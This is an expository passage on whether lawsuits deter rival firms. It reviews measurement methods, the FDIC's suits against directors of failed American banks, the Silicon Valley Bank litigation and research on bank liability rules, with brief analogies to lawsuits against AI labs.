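In *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, Klerman and Lee (2025) review four decades of work and conclude that tried cases do differ from settled ones, but that most studies find win rates other than the 50% Priest and Klein predicted. They also reject Priest and Klein's view that we can learn nothing about the law from win rates, partly because American parties settle only about two thirds of cases, far fewer than Priest and Klein assumed.

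The direction of the bias varies. In one study that Klerman and Lee describe, experts read the files of medical malpractice claims. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of those that did not, so trials made doctors look more careful than the claims as a whole did. Klerman found the opposite in private prosecutions from the thirteenth century. For a time, judges took jury verdicts even in cases that the parties had already settled. Juries found the defendant guilty in 37% of the settled cases and 82% of the others.

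A steady win rate after a landmark suit does not show that firms carried on as before. If they became more careful, there would be far fewer flagrant cases, but parties would still go to court over the close ones.

### Changes that a suit did not cause

Even a perfect list of every risky act would not show whether lawsuits caused firms to change, because firms often change for other reasons at around the same time. A financial crisis, for example, leads to lawsuits against bankers, but it also frightens lenders, raises the cost of borrowing and wipes out some of the most reckless banks, so banks would take less risk afterwards even if nobody sued.

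A second source of false improvement is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one. If 1,000 identical factories each have a 10% chance of a spill in any year, about 100 of them will have one this year. If a regulator sues those 100, about 10 of them will have another spill next year, a 90% drop even though none of them did anything differently. Rivals can seem to improve for the same reason. An industry that averages 10 serious accidents a year will sometimes have 15 by chance. If enforcers tend to sue after such years, the industry will on average look a third safer the year after a suit.

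Enforcement also comes in waves. The FDIC filed two suits against directors and officers of failed banks and thrifts in 2010, 16 in 2011 and 26 in 2012, and was on course for 53 in 2013, according to Cornerstone Research's *Characteristics of FDIC Lawsuits* (2013). Bankers who saw these suits probably expected more, so the effect of any one suit is hard to isolate. New laws often arrive at the same time. As *Everlasting Fraud* (2024) recounts, reforms have often followed financial scandals, and American lawmakers passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 and the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 partly to deter corporate fraud. Kedia and Rajgopal add that the SEC's budget rises after major frauds come to light. A fall in fraud after 2002 could reflect prosecutions, the new law, a larger SEC budget or more suspicious investors.

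Enforcers may act in waves by design rather than out of panic. Eeckhout and colleagues show in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* that police can sometimes minimise crime by concentrating their effort in crackdowns, even if potential offenders know the true odds of detection. Firms that understood such a policy would have adjusted to it before a crackdown began.

The hardest problem may be finding firms that the suit did not affect. Every rival can read about a lawsuit, as every large AI lab could read about California's, so there may be no unaffected group like the patients in a drug trial who do not take the drug. If all the rivals respond equally, comparing them will show no effect, however strong the response.

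### Comparing exposed firms with less exposed ones

Researchers usually address this problem by comparing rivals that could easily face a similar suit with rivals that could not, such as banks that share the punished bank's regulator and banks that have a different one. A difference-in-differences study subtracts the change in the less exposed group from the change in the exposed group. This removes the effect of any shock that affects both groups equally, such as a recession that makes every bank more cautious.

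The method assumes that without the suit the two groups would have changed by the same amount. If the groups moved together in earlier years, this assumption is more believable, but not proven. The method also assumes that the less exposed group hardly reacted to the suit. Suppose a suit leads exposed banks to cut their risk-taking by 10% and less exposed banks to cut theirs by 6%. The study would report a cut of 4 percentage points, when the true effect on the exposed banks was 10%. If the less exposed banks instead took over risky business that the others gave up, and their risk-taking rose by 3%, the study would report a cut of 13 points.

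A database that dates the first public news of misconduct too late can also heavily bias results, according to *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research*, which examines four widely used databases. The late date puts part of the rivals' response in the "before" period.

### Enforcement that varies for unrelated reasons

Researchers can also look for differences in enforcement that are unrelated to how firms behave. Distance from an SEC office is one candidate, because the SEC had not opened a new office since 1954 and so did not choose the locations in response to the frauds of the 1990s. Kedia and Rajgopal found fewer profit-reducing corrections, relative to the number of listed companies, in counties within 100 kilometres of the SEC's headquarters or a regional office.

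The paper describes the effect as very large, with distant counties 3.5 times as likely to have a company correct its accounts. That figure seems to divide a change in the number of companies per county by a rate per company. Being near an office is associated with about 0.1 fewer companies per county correcting their accounts, and the sample average was about 0.34, so the reduction is closer to a third.

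The comparison still assumes that companies near SEC offices are otherwise similar to companies far away. The main analysis left out the smaller San Francisco office, so much of the technology industry was far from the offices it included, and the period covered the dot-com boom. But the results were similar when the researchers included the smaller offices and when they controlled for local growth and for industries that rely heavily on stock options.

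Past enforcement is a weaker guide than distance. Counties where the SEC had acted against more than two companies before 1997 later had fewer corrections, while counties with one or two past cases showed no clear difference. This fits the model of a rival's beliefs, in which firms need to see several cases before they change. But the SEC may already have caught the dishonest companies in those counties, and Kedia and Rajgopal say their data cannot separate the two explanations.

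A change in how the enforcer is organised can give a sharper test, because researchers can compare the same firms before and after. In 2007 the SEC turned six smaller offices, including Boston and San Francisco, into regional offices. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *When the SEC Watches More Closely, Do Companies Take Fewer Risks?*, the affected firms' share prices then became less volatile than other firms', after allowing for movements in the wider market. The affected firms also spent less on research and innovated less, which may be a sign of over-deterrence. The financial crisis began soon afterwards, so these findings depend on it having affected both groups alike.

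Agency budgets and backlogs are imperfect sources of chance variation in which firms get sued. An agency with more money can bring more cases, but if it got the money because of a scandal, firms were probably already being more careful. A long backlog may let a firm avoid a suit by luck, but it may also mean that wrongdoing has become more common. Random selection is best because a firm's conduct can't influence it, but enforcers rarely choose whom to sue that way.

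### Estimating what nobody sees

Some researchers try to estimate hidden wrongdoing directly. Feinstein's *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990) developed a method that uses one equation for whether people break the rules and another for whether an inspector finds out. *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (Feinstein 1991) applied it to American tax audits from 1982 and 1985, using differences in skill between tax examiners. If one examiner finds an average of $800 of unpaid tax and another finds $400 on similar returns, the second must be missing at least half. Feinstein estimated that the average examiner found about half of unreported income, but advised caution about the absolute rate. Comparing examiners shows how much the weaker ones miss relative to the best, but estimating how much the best one misses depends on statistical assumptions.

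Wang (2013), in *Corporate Securities Fraud*, built a similar model for companies, separating the chance that a firm commits fraud from the chance that someone detects it. Hahn, Murray and Manolopoulou (2014), in *A Bayesian partial identification approach to inferring the prevalence of accounting misconduct*, tested a version of Wang's model on simulated data with known answers. That version was more accurate than their own method when its equations had the right form, but badly wrong when they did not.

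Their alternative is to estimate the share of firms that cheat by dividing the share that cheat and get caught by the chance that a cheating firm gets caught. In the records, the share caught was about 0.5% of company-years between 2004 and 2010. The researcher has to assume the chance of getting caught, then see how much the answer changes under other assumptions. With an average detection rate of 30%, none of their eight versions put the share of cheating firms above 15%. The conclusions about which firms cheat were more sensitive to the assumptions. More profitable firms seemed more likely to cheat under one set of assumptions and less likely under another, in which high profits attracted the SEC's attention.

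This approach produces bounds, a range of answers that fit the evidence, instead of a single estimate. It can also show how wrong an assumption would have to be to overturn a result. Suppose reported accidents among a defendant's rivals fall from 30 to 24 after a suit. If outsiders detected 30% of accidents before the suit and between 20% and 40% afterwards, the true number went from 100 to somewhere between 60 and 120, so the researcher can't tell whether accidents rose or fell. They fell unless the share detected dropped by more than a fifth, from 30% to below 24%. The one-fifth threshold is the same whatever the starting share, so the researcher doesn't need to know how many accidents go undetected, only how much the share detected could have changed proportionally.

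## Lawsuits against directors of failed American banks

Studies of American banks avoid some of these measurement problems, because researchers can read the accounts of surviving banks as well as failed ones. When a bank fails, the FDIC, the US agency that insures deposits, often pursues the people who ran it. It did so at 207 of the 539 banks and savings institutions that failed between 2007 and 2020, according to Arni, Butler and colleagues (2022), in *Legal Claims and Administrative Enforcement Proceedings 2008–2013 Banking Crisis*. If suing some managers makes others more careful, researchers should be able to see the effect in the accounts of surviving banks.

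### How the FDIC comes to sue

After a bank fails, the FDIC becomes its receiver, taking over its property and legal rights. These include the right to sue the bank's directors, who oversee the business, and its officers, who run it from day to day, for losses they caused by neglecting their duties. Any money recovered goes towards the bank's debts.

The FDIC opens 11 types of investigation after every bank failure, covering accountants, lawyers and appraisers as well as directors, and soon closes most of them because it finds no viable claim, according to Coates (2026), in *Professional Liability Annual Report for 2025*. It pursues a claim only if it expects to win and the case is worth its cost, given the defendants' insurance and personal wealth. Koch and Okamura quote these two conditions from the FDIC's history of an earlier crisis.

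*Audit of the Professional Liability Claims* explains that the FDIC has at least three years to bring a negligence claim and six to bring a contract claim. It can agree with the likely defendants to extend the deadline. In Koch and Okamura's sample, the average case came about two years and four months after the bank failed. Cornerstone Research found that from mid-2012 the agency filed most of its suits just before the three years ran out. A board that approved bad loans in 2006 and saw its bank fail in 2009 might therefore have faced a suit in 2012, six years after it approved the loans. Directors of other banks would have had to wait just as long to learn what the FDIC thought of those decisions.

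Few of these cases reach a verdict. The FDIC filed 111 suits against directors and officers between 2007 and 2020, so it must have dealt with at least 96 of the 207 institutions without suing. It had concluded 204 of the claims by the end of 2020, and only three had produced verdicts, all in its favour. In the largest, a jury awarded $168.8 million over 66 badly vetted loans that the Californian lender IndyMac had made to property developers, and the FDIC then settled for about $42 million. The agency publishes its settlement agreements, so other boards can at least find out what defendants paid.

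### Negligence and gross negligence

Gross negligence is much worse than an ordinary failure to take reasonable care. State definitions vary, but it usually means something close to reckless disregard of an obvious danger. Directors who approve a large loan after skimming a weak appraisal of the property might be negligent. A court would be more likely to find gross negligence if the bank's own policy forbade the loan and the directors approved it without reading the file.

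The business judgment rule also protects directors from liability for a decision that turned out badly if they made it in good faith, with due care, on full information, within their authority and without a personal interest in the outcome. In some states, a plaintiff in effect has to prove gross negligence. Congress limited this protection in 1989, after many savings and loan associations failed. States may let the FDIC sue for ordinary negligence, but they cannot require it to prove anything worse than gross negligence.

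The same conduct can therefore cost a director money in one state but not in another. Koch and Okamura also cite an observation by the scholars Jonathan Macey and Maureen O'Hara that courts demand more of bank directors during and just after a crisis and then relax. If that is right, directors who take risks late in a boom have mostly seen how courts rule when they are most lenient.

### What the programme is for

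The FDIC does not list deterrence among the programme's aims, and the aims it does list have narrowed. *Professional Liability Annual Report for 2023* (Coates, 2024) gave two purposes, recovering money and holding people accountable, and added that the programme's existence "enhances industry awareness of sound corporate governance standards". *Professional Liability Annual Report for 2024* (Coates, 2025) kept both purposes but dropped the remark about awareness. The report for 2025 gives recovering money as the primary purpose and does not mention accountability. The new wording may not have changed which cases the agency brings, since all three reports say that it pursues only claims that have merit and should repay their cost.

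The programme has paid for itself, recovering $10.7 billion and spending $2.6 billion from 1986 to the end of 2025. Much of the recovered money came from auditors, sellers of mortgage securities and other outsiders. Directors and officers supplied about 30% of recoveries between 2007 and 2024. In 2025 they supplied $4.4 million out of $106 million, and most of the rest came from banks that the FDIC had accused of manipulating LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. In 2014, when the FDIC was still working through the failures of the financial crisis, it recovered $210 million from directors and officers. Only two small banks failed in 2025, so the drop is not evidence that the agency has become more lenient.

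An agency that sues to recover money will skip some of the cases that would matter most for deterrence. A reckless board with no insurance and few assets is a poor target under the FDIC's test, however badly it behaved. Directors who understood the test could lower their chance of being sued by carrying less insurance, without making their bank any safer.

### Which boards the FDIC pursued

Koch and Okamura studied how the agency chooses whom to sue. Some lawyers and insurers suspected that it targeted "deep pockets", meaning banks whose directors had plenty of insurance. The other possibility was that it targeted boards that had gambled for resurrection, meaning they had made big risky bets when their banks were close to failing. Such a bet can look attractive to the bank's owners, who have little left to lose. It could save the bank, while the deposit insurer would bear most of the extra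 loss if the bet failed.

The study covered all 408 American commercial banks that failed between the start of 2007 and June 2012. The FDIC had sued or settled with directors or officers at 161 of them, or 39%. The paper also gives a figure of 35%, which is the same 161 cases divided by 465 failures. That total includes 57 banks that failed later, and the FDIC still had time to bring claims over most of those failures.

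Koch and Okamura drew on the banks' quarterly accounts for financial ratios that the FDIC tells new directors to watch. At least two directors must sign these accounts, so a board can hardly say it never saw the figures.

In the three years before failure, banks that later faced a case relied more, on average, on non-core funding than other failing banks did. Non-core funding is money from sources such as large time deposits, brokers and other lenders instead of ordinary savers, and it tends to leave quickly when a bank gets into trouble. The gap was statistically significant from two years before failure, and over the same two years these banks also grew significantly faster. Yet they looked healthier, reporting fewer overdue loans and more capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. They also set aside less against bad loans until about a year before failure, when their provisions rose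 sharply above those of the other failing banks.

Koch and Okamura interpret this pattern as over-optimism and suggest that rapid growth delayed the recognition of losses. Growth can cause this delay without dishonesty, because many of a fast-growing bank's loans are too new to have gone bad.

Next they used a logistic model to estimate how the odds that the FDIC brought a case varied with each of several characteristics, holding the others fixed. They ran the model separately for each quarter in the three years before failure and adjusted for the year, the bank's regulator and the standard of negligence in its state. Larger banks were more likely to face a case, as were banks whose failure had cost the FDIC more. The coefficient on size was about 0.5 in most of the last eight quarters, which means that a bank twice as large had roughly 40% higher odds of facing a case. Riskier funding also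 predicted a case in every quarter. Fast growth mostly stopped predicting a case once the model accounted for the other ratios.

Using accounts from the quarter of failure, the model identified 56% of the banks with cases and wrongly flagged 15% of the rest. Across 408 banks, that would be about 90 correct warnings, 37 false warnings and 71 cases with no warning. A director who watched these ratios could have foreseen some of the risk of a lawsuit, but the FDIC also acted on information that isn't in the accounts, such as the contents of the loan files.

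In the logistic model, banks with more capital were more likely to face a case. This does not imply that banks should hold less capital, because the model covers only failed banks. Well-capitalised banks seldom fail, so one that does has probably done something else wrong. To avoid this problem, Koch and Okamura fitted a Cox proportional hazards model to 7,733 banks, including the survivors. This model estimates how each characteristic changes a bank's risk of failing at any given time.

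Low capital now raised the risk of failure, with or without a case. So did non-core funding, and its coefficient was larger for failures that led to a case (12.0) than for those that did not (8.7). Fast growth was linked only to failure with a case, and only weakly. Poor profits and a large share of overdue loans predicted failure without a case. The FDIC seems to have pursued boards whose banks had expanded on borrowed money and then collapsed more often than boards whose banks had visibly declined.

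Both theories have some support. The FDIC was more likely to sue when banks and losses were bigger, as an agency seeking money would be, but also when boards were riskier, and the study found no size below which a bank was safe from a case. The model had no data on how much insurance each board carried, so bank size has to stand in for the ability to pay. Some of the apparent preference for risky boards could be a preference for well-insured ones.

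### Did other banks become more careful?

Koch and Okamura also argue that the cases changed how other boards behaved. One of their two pieces of evidence is that the FDIC brought cases less often over time. It pursued directors at 52% of the banks that failed up to June 2010 (133 of 255), but at only 18% of those that failed in the following two years (28 of 153).

Deterrence can't be the main reason for this fall, because the wave of suits had barely begun by the end of 2010. Koch and Okamura themselves say that boards started gambling two to three years before failure, so a bank that failed in late 2010 had taken its risks by 2008, when its directors had seen hardly any suits from this crisis. More likely, the most reckless banks failed first, or the later failures left losses too small to justify the cost of a case.

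Koch and Okamura also compared banks that failed after June 2012 with those that failed earlier. The later ones held more cash and relied more on deposits. Both differences suggest safer funding, which boards might have learned to want from the earlier cases. The table compares these figures with the paper's figures for all American commercial banks.

| Group of banks | Cash, % of assets | Deposits, % of assets |
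|---|---|---|
| Failed by June 2012, FDIC case | 8.7 | 90.5 |
| Failed by June 2012, no case | 9.0 | 90.9 |
| Failed after June 2012 | 14.4 | 93.6 |
| All banks, early 2007 | 4.4 | 80.5 |
| All banks, early 2015 | 10.4 | 82.7 |

Cash rose by five to six percentage points among failing banks and by six points among all banks, so the increase at failing banks was no larger than the industry's. Deposits rose by about three points among failing banks and by two among all banks. This comparison is rough because the dates do not match exactly, but it suggests that the lawsuits account for little of either increase.

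Lawsuits may have made every bank hold more cash, but banks had many other reasons to do so after 2008. The Federal Reserve bought bonds on a huge scale, which left banks with much more cash, and began paying interest on it. Congress raised the limit on insured deposits from $100,000 to $250,000, which gave larger savers less reason to withdraw their money in a panic. Supervisors pressed weak banks to find steadier funding. The property crash also changed which banks were left to fail, because banks that had lent heavily for new housing in 2006 were unlikely to last until 2013. Construction loans made up 27% of lending at the earlier failed banks that led to lawsuits and 17% at those that didn't, but only 9% at the banks that failed later.

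The test also probably misses the banks whose boards the lawsuits frightened into caution, because banks that survived never entered the sample of later failures. The sample is left with the boards that the lawsuits affected least, which would hide a real effect. But the kinds of bank that fail can change even when no bank has changed its conduct, as in the imaginary country with 1,000 risky banks, and that could create an apparent effect where there was none. The comparison cannot show which error is larger. Its groups are also small. The paper lists 60 later failures and only 52 banks in the group without cases, although the FDIC had spared 247 of the banks in the main sample.

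The 2019 journal version reports that "boards of failing banks" responded by using less risky funding, whereas the 2016 working paper referred to bank boards in general. Even this narrower claim assumes that the cases caused the change. It also does not support the paper's broader conclusion that the FDIC sets standards of governance for all banks, because the behavior of a bank close to collapse is weak evidence of how the other 6,500 behave.

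The same data could support a better test, a difference-in-differences comparison of surviving banks. Koch and Okamura recorded whether each state let the FDIC sue for ordinary negligence, but used this only to help predict which boards faced cases. If the suits deterred risk-taking, surviving banks in those states should have reduced their risks more after 2010 than those in states that require gross negligence. The two groups might still have differed even without the suits, because the property crash might have hit their states differently.

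### What directors fear and what they pay

Bank directors knew about the suits. In 2012 *FDIC Blues*, an article in Bank Director, reported that the FDIC and a sister agency had brought claims against directors and officers in about a quarter of the savings-and-loan failures, and told readers to expect many more. Another 813 institutions were then on the regulators' list of problem banks. Koch and Okamura report that when the American Association of Bank Directors surveyed 80 banks in 2014, a director had resigned or a candidate had refused to join at 19 of them (24%) for fear of personal liability.

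The association represents directors, who would like less liability. A bank also counts toward the 19 even if it lost only one person. If each board had ten seats, the survey would cover 800 directors, and one departure or refusal at each of the 19 banks would be about 2% of them. Such losses still hurt a small-town bank with few qualified people to choose from.

Directors' fear of being sued is out of proportion to what they have paid. American Banker's *Liability Concerns Impede Director Recruitment At Banks* (2014) cites the Stanford law professor Michael Klausner, who found only 13 instances between 1981 and 2006 in which a director of any American corporation paid damages or legal costs directly. He concluded that the risk was "far lower than many commentators and board members believe". His count ends before the financial crisis, and the FDIC has pursued directors harder since. Between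 2007 and 2020 it collected more than $114 million from directors' and officers' own assets, according to Arni and colleagues. This was about 9% of the $1.3 billion it recovered from claims against them, although the agency does not always know who paid.

Insurers paid most of the rest. When the FDIC settled over Downey Savings, a California lender, the insurers contributed $28.4 million, the former chairman $1.93 million and the other directors $1.7 million. A few people have paid much more. In 2020 the FDIC took $20.8 million in personal assets over the failure of R-G Premier Bank. But the known personal payments, spread evenly across the roughly 7,900 commercial banks open in 2007, would come to about $14,000 per board over 14 years.

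Insurance is less certain for a director than these totals suggest. Before the crisis, some insurers rewrote a clause that excludes claims by one insured person against another, then argued that it excluded the FDIC's claims because the agency was suing on the failed bank's behalf. Others tried to exclude losses from unpaid loans, the usual subject of these cases. Courts nearly always rejected both arguments, but that took years, during which directors had good reason to worry about losing their homes. Coates recounts that underwriters at Lloyd's of London paid out a $10 million policy on Omni National Bank in 2018 only after they lost a lawsuit and an appeal.

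The threat of a lawsuit can deter directors even when nobody ends up paying, because directors act on the risk they perceive. They also face harms that insurance does not cover, such as years of investigation and a damaged reputation. Koch and Okamura cite earlier research in which directors of companies that faced shareholder suits alleging fraud were more likely to lose their other board seats. IndyMac's former chief executive, Michael Perry, complained publicly that the FDIC's case was damaging his reputation, finances and career. Other bankers could learn of these risks from his complaint.

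But if directors' fear rests on a mistaken belief about who pays, better information should reduce it. Koch and Okamura recommend that the FDIC explain more fully why it sues, and that regulators send each board a comparison of its bank's ratios with those of similar banks. This would help directors see which risks lead to suits, but it might also show them how rarely they pay, so it could make them either more or less cautious.

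Insurers can keep pressure on boards only if they check how careful their clients are. Koch and Okamura cite a 2007 study by Tom Baker and Sean Griffith, who found that insurers of directors and officers do not monitor the risks firms take.

The directors' association's survey also does not show that fear makes anyone more careful, since it counted people who left or stayed away. An outside director who meets with the board once a month may find it easier to resign than to change the bank's lending. Directors with the most wealth and the best reputations have the most to lose, and they may also be the most able to stand up to a reckless chief executive. If they leave, the bank could become riskier, which would be a form of over-deterrence. This is plausible, but the survey cannot show whether it happened because it did not record who left or how their banks fared afterwards.

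### Silicon Valley Bank

In January 2025 the FDIC sued 6 former officers and 11 former directors of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which had failed in March 2023 with $209 billion in assets. The agency accuses them of putting too much money into long-term bonds without protection against rising interest rates, and of paying a "grossly imprudent" $294 million dividend to the bank's parent company less than three months before the collapse, according to Claims Journal (2025). In October 2025 Judge Noël Wise ruled that the defendants must face the suit (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-SVB Executives Must Face FDIC Lawsuit Over Bank's Failure*, 2025). At the end of 2025 it was the FDIC's only pending suit against directors and officers, although two other large banks, Signature and First Republic, had also failed in 2023.

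A separate case has gone to trial. SVB's former parent company wanted back $1.71 billion it had on deposit at the bank, and the FDIC replied that the parent was responsible for larger losses. In February 2026 Judge Beth Labson Freeman held that California's business judgment rule protects directors but not officers, so the court could judge the officers by ordinary negligence (Bloomberg Tax, *Ex-SVB Officers Lose FDIC Fight to Use Stronger Liability Shield*, 2026). In August she found that the officers had been negligent and that the losses cancelled the parent's whole claim.

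Legge sets out the judge's reasons in *Court Finds FDIC-R Entitled to Fully Offset SVB Financial Trust's $1.71B Deposit*. The officers kept buying long-term bonds though they knew the bank was breaching its own limits on interest-rate risk, and they removed the hedges that gave it some protection. An expert she believed put the losses on the bonds at $4.52 billion at least. She found that the directors had failed to supervise the officers but were not grossly negligent in approving the dividend, which stayed within the bank's capital policy. Russ (2026) reports in *2nd Circ. Says FDIC Need Not File Claim To Save SVB Setoff* that an appeals court rejected a further argument by the parent company in September.

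The former executives were not parties to that case, so the judgment does not decide what they owe. Because the court held officers and directors to different legal standards, it found that the dividend was part of the officers' breach of duty but that the directors who approved it were not grossly negligent. Officers of other Californian banks now have more reason to fear a suit than the directors who supervise them.

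SVB's managers took these risks in 2021 and 2022, after the FDIC had pursued people at some 200 failed institutions. This is only weak evidence against deterrence, because lawsuits could make such conduct rarer without ending it, and a single failure is little guide to how often it happens. The case does show how immediate pay can work against the threat of a later lawsuit. The chief financial officer received his highest-ever cash bonus, about $1.4 million, for 2021, and the judge found that the pay scheme had encouraged him. The FDIC sued more than three years later.

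## Changes in how far bank directors and owners are liable

The effects of FDIC suits are hard to study because the agency chooses defendants based on their conduct. A change in the law on directors' liability is easier to study because it applies to a whole class of banks, regardless of how reckless each has been, on a date that no single bank chose. Similar banks outside the class, such as those across a state border, can serve as a comparison group.

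A suit against one firm deters its rivals only if the rivals' managers come to think they are more likely to have to pay themselves, and take less risk as a result. Studies of liability law test only the second step, because a new law changes managers' own liability directly. Evidence that managers respond to such laws therefore doesn't prove that suits deter rivals. But managers who ignored a change in their own liability would be unlikely to respond to a suit against another firm.

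### Savings banks in Lower Saxony

Most German banks have a supervisory board of outside directors, who monitor the managers and cannot hold executive posts. The savings banks are mostly public bodies backed by local governments, and lawyers commonly assumed that their outside directors had a privileged legal status like that of civil servants. In 2004 the state of Lower Saxony made these directors more accountable and increased their liability. *Board Accountability and Risk Taking in Banking* (Körner, 2012) used difference-in-differences to estimate the effect on the banks' risk.

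In July 2005 Germany abolished the public guarantees that had made it impossible for savings banks to default. Losing the guarantees gave Lower Saxony's savings banks a reason to be careful apart from the reform, so comparing those banks before and after the reform would have been misleading. Savings banks in other states lost their guarantees too, so they can serve as a comparison. If, to use invented numbers, capital rose from 4.5% to 5.2% of assets in Lower Saxony and from 4.5% to 4.9% elsewhere, the reform's estimated effect would be the difference between the two rises, 0.3 percentage points.

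Something else, such as a local boom, might have happened in Lower Saxony at the same time, so Körner also used a triple-difference method. This subtracts the change in a second kind of bank, which the reform did not cover. If cooperative banks in Lower Saxony gained 0.1 points more capital than cooperative banks elsewhere, the estimate would fall from 0.3 to 0.2.

He found that the savings banks subject to the reform increased their capital and their liquid assets, the cash and easily sold securities that help a bank survive withdrawals. The end of the guarantees affected some regions more than others, because some of the regional banks that work with savings banks lost more of their credit rating, but he adjusted for this. It is harder to rule out the effect of another event that affected only Lower Saxony's savings banks, because the reform happened only there. The reform also changed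 several governance rules at once, so liability may not explain the whole increase.

Körner searched German news for liability cases in Lower Saxony after 2004 and found none. He concludes that suits against outside directors are rare partly because the threat of being sued makes directors more careful. The banks' decision to add capital fits this explanation, because they would have had less reason to do so if suits were rare only because nobody bothered to bring them.

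### Bankers who married before or after a law

American national banks in the nineteenth century had double liability. If a bank failed, its shareholders lost their investment and could also have to pay its creditors up to the same amount. Bank presidents, who ran the banks from day to day, typically owned 10–20% of the shares, so they could lose a lot of money if their bank failed.

How much a president could lose also depended on when he had married. Traditionally a wife's property became her husband's, but from the 1840s states began to let women who married after a certain date keep their own. In an example from an article on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, a banker with $100 marries a woman with $100 and invests $75 in his bank. If the bank fails, the authorities can claim another $75 from the household if the couple married before the law, but only the husband's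 remaining $25 if they married after it.

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) used this difference to study New England banks between 1867 and 1880. Because states passed their laws in different years and bankers married at different ages, the researchers could adjust for a president's state, age and age at first marriage. They found that banks whose presidents had married after the law held more loans and securities relative to their capital. The difference was 7 to 10 percentage points, so a bank with $100,000 of capital would have held $7,000 to $10,000 more in risky assets.

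Protected presidents also delayed admitting losses and made more risky and fraudulent loans. Their banks lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. Two other results make it less likely that these differences arose simply because men who married later were bolder. The effect was strongest for presidents with rich wives, who gained the most protection, and a bank's leverage rose when a protected president replaced an unprotected one.

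Less risky banking might have left useful projects without funding. A research brief from the Cato Institute, a think tank, describes a test of this on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the 1870 census. Firms were more likely to use steam power, which was expensive to install, in counties with more bank capital, but it made no difference whether the presidents managing that capital were protected. Steam power is only one kind of investment, so less risky banking could still have reduced other kinds.

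Modern bankers can sometimes arrange privately the kind of protection that New England bankers got from a legislature. According to the VoxEU article, Dick Fuld, the former head of the failed investment bank Lehman Brothers, "sold" his $13.5 million Florida house to his wife for $100 in 2009, when calls to sue bankers were loudest. A manager alarmed by a suit against a rival could do the same without making the firm any less risky.

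### Double liability in the Great Depression

By the 1920s some states had limited liability for shareholders of the banks they regulated, while neighboring states still imposed double liability. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) compared about 4,200 state-regulated banks across these borders during the Depression. It paired neighboring states in the same Federal Reserve district, because the regional Reserve Banks responded to the crisis very differently. Banks with limited liability were 29% more likely to get into distress, which the study defined as closing for good, suspending business, being taken over or needing new capital in an emergency. The result held when the study used nationally regulated banks, which had double liability everywhere, to control for local shocks.

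In 1928, however, the limited-liability banks had neither borrowed more nor held less cash than the others. The researchers suggest that these banks had made riskier loans or had taken bigger risks once losses began. Another possibility is that depositors were quicker to run on them.

Anderson, Barth and Choi, in *Does Increased Shareholder Liability Always Reduce Bank Moral Hazard?*, focus more on depositors. They compared New York, where state banks had double liability, with New Jersey, where they did not, again using national banks to account for other differences between the states. They found no significant difference in cash or capital between 1925 and mid-1929. During the Depression, New Jersey's limited-liability banks lost about an extra 2.75% of their deposits every six months. The researchers argue that double liability made shareholders more cautious but also protected depositors,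 who then had less reason to watch the bank and withdraw their money if it took risks, so the two effects could cancel out.

Aldunate and colleagues think the withdrawals reflect the worse health of limited-liability banks, not more watchful depositors. The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest, since both found no difference in cash or capital ratios before the crash. Measuring risk only by those ratios would have missed the higher rate of distress that followed.

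Some evidence suggests that depositors had been restraining banks. Mitchener and Richardson, in *Does “Skin in the Game” Reduce Risk Taking?*, found that banks in limited-liability states took on more leverage and risk, particularly where the state made them join the FDIC, whose insurance gives depositors little reason to watch their bank. Earlier research on these old liability rules is mixed, and one study that Aldunate and colleagues cite found fewer failures under limited liability during banking crises. Aldunate and colleagues' own comparison is more convincing because it matches individual banks by region and size, but it covers a single crisis.

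### When shareholders do the suing

Some liability rules may have the opposite effect on banks. In a derivative suit, shareholders sue a company's directors or managers on the company's behalf, and the company receives any money left after legal fees. Shareholders are supposed to first ask the board to sue, but courts used to excuse them if asking would be futile, and plaintiffs could often show this by naming most of the directors as defendants. Twenty-three American states passed universal demand laws between 1989 and 2005. These laws require shareholders to ask the board in every case, and boards nearly always refuse.

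Degl'Innocenti, Fiordelisi and colleagues, in *Shareholder Litigation and Bank Risk*, studied 976 bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, from 1986 to 2008. The laws, which made shareholder suits harder to bring, applied to 224 of them. Risk fell after a law took effect, although it should have risen if fear of these suits had been restraining it. The main measure was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. It averaged 5.3% and dropped by about 0.3 percentage points. Two broader measures of share-price volatility fell by about 6%.

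The banks also set stricter terms for risky borrowers and cut back on real estate loans, mortgage-backed securities and credit card lending.

Banks in the adopting states had not begun to diverge significantly from the others in the year before the laws, and the result held when the researchers compared them with similar-sized banks within 100 miles in a bordering state. The main calculations treat each bank in each year as almost independent evidence, though the law changed for a whole state at once. This tends to make a result look more certain than it is. But when the researchers assigned the laws to random states and years 5,000 times, the real estimates fell outside the whole range of estimates this produced.

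The response is still surprisingly large. The paper cites evidence from listed companies that the laws cut the yearly chance of a derivative suit by 0.6 percentage points, from an average of 1.4%. Either bank directors feared these suits far more than their likelihood justified, or something else about the laws or the states contributed to the response.

Degl'Innocenti and colleagues attribute the result to the interests of the shareholders who sue. Depositors and other lenders supply most of a bank's money, so shareholders keep the gains from a successful gamble and pass on much of the loss from a bad one. Shareholder suits push managers to serve shareholders, who in a bank may want more risk. When the suits became harder to bring, managers could pay more attention to the bank's safety. Other research the paper cites found that companies in general borrowed more after these laws, as one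 would expect if fear of suits had been holding them back.

The FDIC's suits differ because the agency sues on behalf of a failed bank's creditors, who bear the losses. Suits against AI companies can differ in the same way. California is suing OpenAI to protect the public, but a lab's shareholders might sue its directors because the share price fell. Those shareholders could gain from a risky release if nothing went wrong. If the account of the banks is right, a wave of shareholder suits could lead rival labs to protect their share price without taking more care to avoid harming outsiders.

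### Who joins the board

Degl'Innocenti and colleagues found that universal demand laws, which reduced the threat of lawsuits, also led bank boards to have a larger share of outside directors and more independent directors with financial expertise. Banks may therefore have become less risky partly because they had better directors, rather than because existing directors' fear of lawsuits changed.

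Sweden instead increased liability in 2015, when it introduced penalties of up to €5 million on directors of financial firms for breaking regulations. The law firm Setterwalls noted that the maximum was far above normal administrative penalties in Sweden, and that even a fraction of it could mean "personal disaster" for an individual.

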